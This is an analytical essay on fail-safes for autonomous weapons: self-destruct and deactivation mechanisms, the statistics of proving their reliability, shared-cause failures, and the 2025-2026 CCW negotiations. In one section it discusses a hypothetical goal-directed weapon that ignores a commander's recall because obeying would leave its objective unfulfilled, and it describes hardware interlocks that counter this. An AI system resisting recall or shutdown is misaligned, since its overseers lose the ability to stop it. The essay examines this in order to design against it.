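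Both mechanisms leave a period in which nobody can safely assume that the mines have stopped working. American bomb-disposal teams normally wait 22 days before they approach Gator duds. This covers the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus a safety margin of about half that time. They then usually blow the duds up from a distance.

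## Why is it hard to guarantee that a fail-safe will work?

A self-destruct mechanism can work as designed and still kill the convoy's passengers if the mines scattered over the district all explode on schedule while the passengers are standing among them. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is knowing what it will do in a given circumstance and with what effects. An anti-personnel mine may be reliable, exploding every time something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody can predict who will step on it or when.

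To guarantee that a geofence will work as a fail-safe, testers would have to show that it reliably turns a munition back at its boundary and that turning back will help. They can measure how often the munition turns back, although this is expensive, but they cannot measure whether turning back will help because that depends on where civilians are when the weapon is used.

### The price of proof

Suppose an army wants to show that a fail-safe misses fewer than one stop in 1,000. In each trial, testers create a situation in which the weapon should stop and record whether it does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.001, the army needs 2,995 trials without a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which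 proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, gives the same figure, along with 299 trials for a rate of 1 in 100 and 29 for 1 in 10.

A single failure in the series raises the number of trials needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. A weapon that meets the army's requirement can also fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the army's limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. It would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

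The shorter a test is, the more likely an unsafe system is to pass it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that an AI model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 tries has a 73% chance of producing none in a 313-question safety test. A weapon that fails to stop once in 1,000 times would have the same chance of passing a test of 313 trials.

Running 3,000 trials costs $300 million if each trial uses up a $100,000 munition. With a $1,000 drone, the trials cost $3 million, which a large army could afford. Testers could reuse any drone that survives, but 3,000 trials of the same ten drones mostly show that those ten work, not that the next 10,000 from the factory will.

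Engineers need fewer trials if they already have good reason to trust the design. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method that takes this earlier confidence into account, while making the least favourable assumptions consistent with it. If engineers start out 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, about 830 clean trials make them 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. But they need grounds for the initial 90%, and while they have long experience with clockwork timers, they have very little with software that recognises refugees.

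Another approach is to gather evidence in stages after a system enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of airliner might make 1,000 test flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights in service. It argues that certification only needs to justify the first six months with a small fleet, and that a clean record then justifies the next six months with a larger one. This would be slow for a weapon's fail-safe, which gets a real test only when the exclusion zone fails. If that happens on one mission in 100, the army needs 300,000 missions to collect 3,000 tests, and somebody has to find out each time whether the weapon stopped.

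### The standards for destruct systems and fuzes

On American test ranges, safety officers can end the flight of a missile that goes off course, for example by blowing it up. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires these destruct systems to be at least 99.9% reliable at 95% confidence, which is the 1 in 1,000 failure rate used above. The council considers this requirement met if the manufacturer follows the council's rules on design, component tests and checks before launch, so it doesn't require 3,000 trials.

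Under those rules, no single failure may disable the system, so most parts come in pairs with separate batteries, cables and connectors, and engineers mount the two sets apart so that one blow does not break both. The system must work even if the missile's other equipment fails. Independent reviewers check the software, including what happens if a single bit in memory flips, and later changes need the same checks and approval.

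The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance for commercial rockets from the US aviation regulator, describes a lower tier of 90% reliability. It covers flights on which a foreseeable failure would cause, on average, between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties in areas outside the operator's control. Above 0.01, the stricter tier applies. A munition that hits a bus with 30 people aboard could cause up to 3,000 times the 0.01 threshold, so by this standard even a very cheap drone needs a highly reliable fail-safe. The FAA also treats a destruct system's reliability as zero if the system cannot survive the conditions in which it may have to act. If the same rule applied to weapons, an abort link that always fails under jamming would be rated at zero reliability, however well it did in trials.

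Fuzes have even stricter limits. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army presentation, Redington (2024) states that no more than one fuze in a million may arm by accident before launch, and no more than one in 1,000 before the munition is a safe distance away. Proving the first limit would take about three million trials, so engineers instead calculate the probability with a fault tree, a diagram of everything that could go wrong. They multiply the probabilities of faults that must occur together, and roughly add those of faults that can each cause a failure alone. They may assume that a software fault is certain to happen, as long as something else, such as a mechanical barrier, keeps the total probability within the limit.

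These limits protect the side that fires the weapon. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the American fuze standard, they apply only until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection, so they do not cover civilians near the target. Another rule in that edition, which is closer to self-neutralisation, requires the firing energy in an electrically fired munition to drain away within 30 minutes of the end of the fuze's arming life, or of a fault in the fuze.

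A cheap drone could probably meet the 1-in-1,000 standard for a simple mechanism. Artillery shells are also mass-produced, and their fuzes work because they respond to plain physical events such as the shock of firing. A timer that cuts power to the detonator is about as simple. A full destruct system would be harder to fit, because duplicate receivers and batteries add weight and leave less for the warhead. The Range Commanders Council allows case-by-case exceptions for small vehicles, and lets some remotely piloted aircraft use their ordinary control link as the second path.

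Frequent software updates would be a bigger problem than price. A workshop that updates a drone's software every two weeks and wants fresh proof each time has to run more than 200 trials a day. Neither standard helps with recognising that civilians have arrived. On a test range, an officer makes that kind of judgement and the destruct system only has to carry out the command.

### Two safeguards that fail together

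Adding a second safeguard helps less when a single cause can disable both. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, that shared cause occurs with probability 0.001, and separate failures coincide with probability 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 900, so the pair fails about 11 times as often as it would if the safeguards were independent.

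A third safeguard of the same kind barely helps, as the table shows. The table assumes that each safeguard fails one time in 100 and that a shared cause can disable all of them.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards all fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 12.3% | 1 in 765 | 1 in 813 |
| 56.8% | 1 in 175 | 1 in 176 |

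The last two shares come from a case study of nuclear power plant controls. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) estimated the shared portion at 12.3% for hardware and 56.8% for software by scoring the design, not by counting real failures. The high software figure is not surprising, because the software had little diversity and copies of a program contain the same mistakes.

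Using different designs for the safeguards helps, but they can still fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that diversity brought useful gains in experiments with conventional software, though usually much smaller ones than if the designs had failed independently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that sensors working on different principles can reduce shared weaknesses but not remove them. When nobody knows how far two safeguards depend on each other, Srivastava assumes the worst case, in which they always fail together, so two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times count as no better than one.

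Four shared causes matter most for the weapons discussed here.

| Shared cause | Safeguards it can disable together | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Abort command and satellite-based geofence | Timer |
| Power loss | Abort receiver, camera and electrically fired self-destruct | An electric fuze cannot fire without power |
| Software fault | Timer, geofence and abort command, if one computer handles them all | A separate timer that cuts the firing circuit |
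| Wrong map | Geofence, no-strike list and the operator's own display | Timer |

A simple separate timer survives most of these, although it may act too late.

A safeguard can also fail just when it is needed. If an enemy jams a link for 1% of the hours in a year, the link looks 99% reliable. But civilians tend to flee when the front moves, and jamming may be heavy then. If the enemy jams the link during 30% of the hours when civilians are on the road, the abort command fails 30% of the time it is needed.

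### Why trial results may not hold in war

The 2,995 trials are evidence of how the weapon will behave only if they resemble the situations in which it will be used. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that nobody can set an upper limit below 100% on the chance of a new kind of failure before seeing test results, unless they assume something about how failures are distributed. Its method calculates a valid limit from the results, but in the simplest case it assumes that every input comes independently from the same distribution, which a war can change. The ICRC says that testers cannot try every possible input to an autonomous system, or even know what percentage of its possible outputs they have seen.

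Experts can also misjudge the worst case when no enemy is involved. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. The helium escaped much faster than in the worst accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible, according to Sakharov (2026) in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*.

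Software updates make old trials partly obsolete. Srivastava proposes a register that lists which parts of a system each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change to one part invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. New camera software, for example, would not invalidate the trials of a clockwork timer. Nobody has yet tested whether this register improves decisions, and it works only if engineers know all the dependencies.

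Learned components make this harder because developers do not write the rules these components follow. Retraining a detector on pictures of new enemy trucks may change how it classifies ambulances, and engineers cannot tell by reading the code. A detector can also get worse without being retrained. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of uniforms that change during a war, so that the training data no longer match what the weapon encounters.

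The number of situations to test grows very quickly when weapons work together. If each of 20 munitions can be searching, attacking, returning or disarmed, the group has 4²⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Some combinations could defeat a fail-safe that works well on a single munition. For example, designers may program a swarm to replace any member that drops out. If one munition stops because a bus has arrived, the others may treat it as lost and send another to the same place. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, gives unpredictable interactions between subsystems as one reason why nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons. Even without interactions, if 200 munitions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to stop, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them fails.

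Testers also treat failures as random, but an enemy looks for ways to cause them. A condition that makes the weapon fail may turn up once in 1,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can reproduce it every day. The ICRC expects constant attempts in war to deceive the sensors of autonomous weapons.

### Stops that the enemy causes

Besides jamming, an enemy may be able to cause a false stop by triggering any safeguard that responds to events outside the weapon. In a hypothetical campaign, civilians enter the area on 1% of missions, and the enemy provokes a stop on another 30%. Only about one stop in 31 then protects anyone, and the commander sees the other 30 as lost attacks.

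The commander will be tempted to make the fail-safe less sensitive or switch it off. That may be a reasonable response to the 30 stops, but it also removes the protection in the remaining case, and the reliability that testers measured no longer applies. A fixed timer is less vulnerable to this pressure because the enemy cannot make it run faster. Designers could also prevent crews from changing the setting in the field.

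### What each mistake costs

Range officers can be cautious because if a destruct system goes off by mistake, the owner only loses a missile. The Range Commanders Council allows a single fault to cause such a stop if it endangers nobody and the owner formally accepts the risk. In war, a false stop can lead to deaths, for example aboard a ship under missile attack, or in a town that stays under fire because a munition wrongly failed to attack a rocket launcher.

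Let *q* be the probability that civilians are present, *M* the harm from a missed stop and *F* the harm from a false one. Stopping is the better choice when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, or when *q* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed stop is 20 times as bad as a false one, the weapon should stop whenever the probability exceeds about 5%. If the two are equally bad, as they might be for a ship under attack, the threshold is 50%.

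The same reasoning can help set the hypothetical monitor that checks the district 60 times. In the table below, civilians are present on one mission in 20, and each missed lawful attack counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Setting of the monitor | Average cost per mission if a missed stop costs 20 | Average cost per mission if a missed stop costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 95% of valid missions, misses civilians 9% of the time | 0.99 | 1.35 |
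| Stops 45%, misses 25% | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Stops 6%, misses 54% | 0.60 | 2.76 |
| Stops 0.6%, misses 76% | 0.77 | 3.81 |
| No launch at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If one missed stop is judged to be as bad as 20 lost attacks, the best setting is one that fails to stop for civilians more than half the time. If it is judged to be as bad as 100, it is better not to launch the munition at any setting. Engineers can supply the error rates, but somebody else has to decide how many lost attacks to accept to spare a busload of people. The law limits that decision, because an attacker who learns that the target is civilian must stop, whatever military advantage is lost.

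### Would a goal-directed weapon obey a recall?

Colijn and Podar worry about a more unusual scenario, in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a crisis has eased. The system has orders to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as contradicting that objective and carries on.

The reasoning behind this is sound. If a program chooses whatever action best serves its objective, and being recalled would leave the objective unfulfilled, then ignoring the recall scores higher, unless the designers make obedience part of the objective or keep the recall out of the program's control. But the scenario is hypothetical, and Colijn and Podar report no test in which a weapon behaved this way. It also does not fit most of the weapons in use when the ICRC surveyed them in 2019, which generally followed simple fixed rules and, like mines, had no objective to weigh against an order.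 The argument matters more for future weapons that make their own plans.

Fuze engineers treat software as certain to fail, and this approach addresses much of the worry. If the abort command opens a switch in the firing circuit that the planning software cannot close again, it doesn't matter whether the software would have ignored the command because of its objective or an ordinary bug. The software might still fly the weapon out of radio range, where the command cannot reach it. A permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it would cover that case too, provided that the timer is also outside the software's control.

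### People fail too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody has shown a human crew to be 99.9% reliable either. People misidentified their targets in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases and in many of the attacks that harmed Afghan civilians. If an autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes, it would be perverse to reject it for falling short of a standard that people do not meet.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on a fair comparison. The autonomous weapon and the human-controlled alternative would have to face the same targets in the same kind of area, with the same jamming and the same chance of civilians arriving. The alternative should be the best one the army could really use, such as a recallable drone with a rested operator. The comparison should count both missed stops and false stops over whole missions, because a weapon that does well in its first ten minutes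 may do badly in its fifth hour, when the information it had at activation is out of date.

An average also doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or all at once. If 100 crews each have an independent 1% chance of a wrong attack, the army can expect about one wrong attack, and a dozen would be extremely unlikely. If 100 munitions share a software flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing that day, the average is also one, but if the flaw appears, all 100 attack wrongly.

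The total number of mistakes also depends on the number of attacks. If an autonomous weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack, but is cheap enough for an army to launch five times as many attacks, the total will be two and a half times as high.

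## What do governments now require of such fail-safes?

Engineers can show that a fail-safe is reliable enough only if someone has decided how reliable it must be. Governments set a reliability figure in 1996 for the self-destruct mechanisms of scattered anti-personnel mines. The main American policy on autonomous weapons contains no such figure, and neither does the draft that states discussed under the CCW in December 2025.

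### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A more important rule for fail-safes is that the weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.

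A weapon that has lost its link cannot get further input, so it has to stop once it reaches its limits. The rule works like a timer and a geofence that disarm the weapon by default, but losing the link changes nothing while the weapon is still within those limits. The munition in the convoy example hits the leading truck at 11.04, inside the district and nearly three hours before its time runs out, so it complies with the limits on time and area. The 2023 version also mentions other operational constraints that the commander intended. A commander could use this to add a condition, such as the limit of three moving vehicles suggested earlier, but the directive doesn't require it.

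The directive is stricter about weapons that are carried on uncrewed vehicles and need a person to choose their targets. If such a weapon loses contact, it must not select new targets by itself. A weapon approved to select its own targets is not under the same restriction. This is logical, since that is the weapon's purpose, but it means the restriction can stop applying to a drone when its designers make it more autonomous.

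Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and check after software changes that the safety features still work. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive calls for designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures but gives no failure rate, so an engineer with a small budget could argue that one missed stop in 100 is the minimum, while another could insist on one in 10,000.

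Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them. Supervised weapons that fire at equipment such as incoming missiles to defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks, like the Phalanx gun, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. The directive does not apply to mines, which have the longest record among autonomous weapons of staying active when they were no longer wanted.

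### Off switches in other policies

In 2023 the United States also launched a non-binding political declaration on the military use of AI, which dozens of other governments have endorsed. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. That would cover a drone that flies off course, but it is less clear that it would cover the convoy, because the munition there behaves as its designers intended and only the area has changed.

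In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, China defined the weapons it thought states should address by five features. One was that nobody could terminate the weapon once it had started, and the others included the ability to learn and expand its own functions. If a weapon must have all five features to qualify, the definition covers very little, because a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a receiver and a stop command. The definition also leaves open whether a weapon counts as impossible to terminate when it has a stop command but the enemy is jamming it.

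### What "and/or" permits

Under the 18 December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner", has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism, or both. They should also limit its operation to "a defined perimeter" and its use to military objects, and restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

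Because of "and/or", a state can comply by providing an abort command, a built-in mechanism, or both. The first option would allow a munition that stays armed indefinitely after the enemy jams its link, provided that the abort command works in time when the link is up. The second would allow a munition that nobody can contact and that destroys itself at 14.00, three hours after the convoy drives in. The passengers would be unprotected from the first munition while its link is jammed, and from the second until 14.00.

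Replacing "and/or" with "and" would go too far, because it would rule out weapons that cannot receive orders, including buried mines and missiles that search for targets after launch. Some states would never accept that. The ICRC's proposal avoids this problem by allowing a built-in mechanism only where supervision and deactivation are not feasible. Under the December draft, an army could choose the mechanism even where they were feasible, for example because it was cheaper than a radio.

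"Timely" has a similar weakness, because the draft doesn't say what deactivation must precede. An order that takes 25 seconds can stop a munition that is still circling, but not one that is 20 seconds from hitting a bus. If the deadline is the end of the military operation, an order that arrives the next day would count as timely. A stricter text could require deactivation before the next attack, but a state would then have to show that it can notice the civilians as well as send the order.

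The word doesn't apply to the built-in mechanisms. A mine has a self-destruct mechanism whether it destroys itself after four hours or after a year. The treaty rule for scattered anti-personnel mines sets deadlines and maximum failure rates, but the December draft sets neither. Under the draft, states should test autonomous weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. A state would satisfy this provision if it tested a self-destruct mechanism, found that it failed one time in five and told its operators so.

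The perimeter may be of any size, and nobody has to check that it is empty. Like any geofence, it does not protect people who walk in. Two other provisions could have helped them. One prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The other restricted targets to military objects, so a commander could not have set the weapon to attack a type of truck that both soldiers and refugees drive.

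### The final report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report after a last week of talks in Geneva. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The agreed text is non-binding, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours.

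Delegates described the losses the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table combines these statements with the debate during the final week.

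| Measure | In December 2025 | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | States "should ensure" it | No delegation that listed losses named it |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | States "should ensure" them | Still in the chair's proposal during the final week |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Included with the other limits | Missing from that proposal; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back |
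| Use against military objects only | States "should" restrict use to them | The ICRC asked for a similar restriction to be put back |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | States "should ensure" it | Norway and France said it was not in the final report |
| Reliability and predictability | Not mentioned | Present in June, gone from the final report |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | "Prohibited" | Brazil said the final report did not recognise this ban |

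The first measure matters most here, and the evidence on whether it survived is mixed. Brazil, Norway, Ireland, France, Mexico and Cuba each listed omissions they regretted, and none mentioned deactivation or self-destruction, which suggests that some version survived. But Norway said that the report lists only some of the measures for keeping human control, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply control in practice. Maat for Peace, an observer organisation, still insisted that people must be able to intervene immediately and disable a system. The ICRC thinks the report restates general principles instead of giving developers and users specific operational guidance. Even if the deactivation measure survived, the text that contains it is non-binding.

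The wording on reliability was removed, restored and then removed again during the negotiations. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the chair had deleted an earlier passage requiring effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Ireland said that the draft of 5 June again recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the latest revision, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. The report that the group adopted the next night did not contain them. Brazil's statement that every earlier version had included them is therefore wrong about the December version, but they were indeed removed very late.

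A general call for reliability would have given later negotiators agreed wording to which they could add a number, though it would not itself have specified how many missed stops an engineer could allow. Without it, a state that wants a failure rate for self-destruct mechanisms must first reopen the argument about whether reliability belongs in the text.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports another deletion that affects fail-safes: the references to design and development. The December draft said that states must take its measures into account when they design and develop a weapon as well as when they use it. A commander can set a timer to one hour instead of six, but cannot add a receiver or a second battery to a finished munition. If the duties begin with use, the commander's only remaining precaution may be not to use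 the weapon. However, the chair said that the final report has measures for various stages of a weapon's life, so developers may still have some duties.

### A list of duties or a list of suggestions?

Delegates spent much of the final week debating how strongly to word the measures. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows that Israel saw them as practical tools that a state may use in particular circumstances. Israel proposed introducing them with "can include, where appropriate". Canada also denied that they were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional, and Pakistan did not want states to pick among the measures at their convenience.

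The ICRC argued that all the measures were necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It pointed out that they were already very general, with no maximum area or period, and that armed forces already applied them to existing weapons. It said that making such a weak minimum optional would make it meaningless. This is a fair point about deactivation, because a state that can satisfy the measure with any self-destruct mechanism, however unreliable, gives up very little by accepting it as a duty.

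The chair's compromise was an introductory line that Norway praised for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may have been the only way to get agreement, but it leaves the dispute to whoever has to apply the text. If a government buys a munition with no off switch, both the government and its critics can cite that line in their favor.

The chair explained a similar difficulty when he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible later negotiations.

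### Does a decision at activation settle the matter?

Delegates came closest to addressing an exclusion zone that is no longer clear when they disputed one sentence in the draft. The chair proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will be lawful. Pakistan's delegate feared that this determination could replace control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. On that reading, the officer in the convoy example meets the requirement at 8.00 and still meets it after the trucks arrive at 11.00.

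Ireland wanted people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Norway supported this and added that this ability must include cases where changed circumstances require a new assessment. It based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57.

Singapore objected that the Irish wording implied constant human control, which it said would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. In air defence, it said, a threat arrives within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that it wasn't asking for constant control, only that when the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

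Singapore's example is a good reason not to require human approval for each shot. It is a weaker reason to do without an off switch, because the crew of a ship's gun can still turn it off between attacks. It also has little bearing on a munition that searches a district for more than five hours. A rule could treat the two weapons differently by basing the required ability to stop them on how long they stay active. A short engagement would then need only a decision beforehand.

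Israel went further than Singapore and also wanted to delete the human determination. It argued that IHL does not require one for each use, and that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, settings and mission planning. This argument fits a radar-hunting munition over open sea fairly well, but over a town, the settings can only reflect what somebody foresaw when choosing them.

Pakistan distinguished acting with care, which is a standard of conduct, from being able to stop a weapon, which is a capacity. The word "control" tends to obscure this difference, but a careful commander can launch a weapon that nobody can recall. The final report recognises the need for "control and human judgment", and Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Indirect control could include a timer set before launch, so the principle alone does not guarantee that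 anyone can intervene later.

### The review conference of November 2026

The five-day review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate. Its Swiss president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that it could be a binding protocol to the CCW. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

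The choice of verb does not prevent a treaty, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one was still possible. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can keep the result non-binding. Procedural disagreements also stopped the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention, including its protocol on mines.

Support for a treaty has grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That vote commits a government to much less than a treaty would, so the September count is probably a better guide to how many states would work for a treaty.

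### Why states disagree about a treaty

Russia says IHL already applies in full to these weapons, and that it has seen no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also argues that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm of war. Russia's position would let each army decide whether a weapon needs an abort command, a timer or neither.

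The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, Reuters reported, and Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. At the September preparatory meeting, the American delegate called the agreement on human control a major advance but said states needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when they should review a modified weapon. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, subgroups on technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In Directive 3000.09, the United States accepts a duty to stop at preset limits as a matter of policy. It therefore seems to object to a treaty less because of what such a rule would say than because of who could write and change it.

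Türkiye joined the consensus in September on stated conditions. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said in the session shortly before adoption that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis of a binding instrument. The delegate also said that "must" could refer only to duties a state already had. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to cancel an attack. Türkiye did not accept that the text required constant direct control over a weapon, and it ruled out any reading that would make states share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

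The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It regretted that the November conference did not agree to negotiate one. It argues that states can settle the remaining questions in the negotiations themselves, without the further preparation some want first. Austria adds that the technology is spreading too quickly for more open-ended discussion, and that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand expects a binding text to set common standards and strengthen compliance. Norway also aims for a binding instrument, but would combine it with practical guidelines.

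Singapore also hopes for binding rules but doubts that a premature treaty would achieve much if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Russia, China and the United States, for example, never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which other states concluded outside the CCW. That treaty changed what its members may use, but it did not stop the United States from giving Ukraine anti-personnel mines. A treaty on fail-safes without the main producers would probably have the same limits. It could still lead manufacturers who want to sell to its members to include an off switch for all buyers, since building one version is cheaper than building two.

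The technical subgroups that the United States proposed would be a sensible place to discuss failure rates, whatever legal form the instrument takes. Governments could report how many self-destruct mechanisms they tested, on what kind of ground, and how many failed, without disclosing source code. Deactivation would be harder to reduce to a single figure, because a useful standard would have to specify the jamming conditions as well as the percentage.
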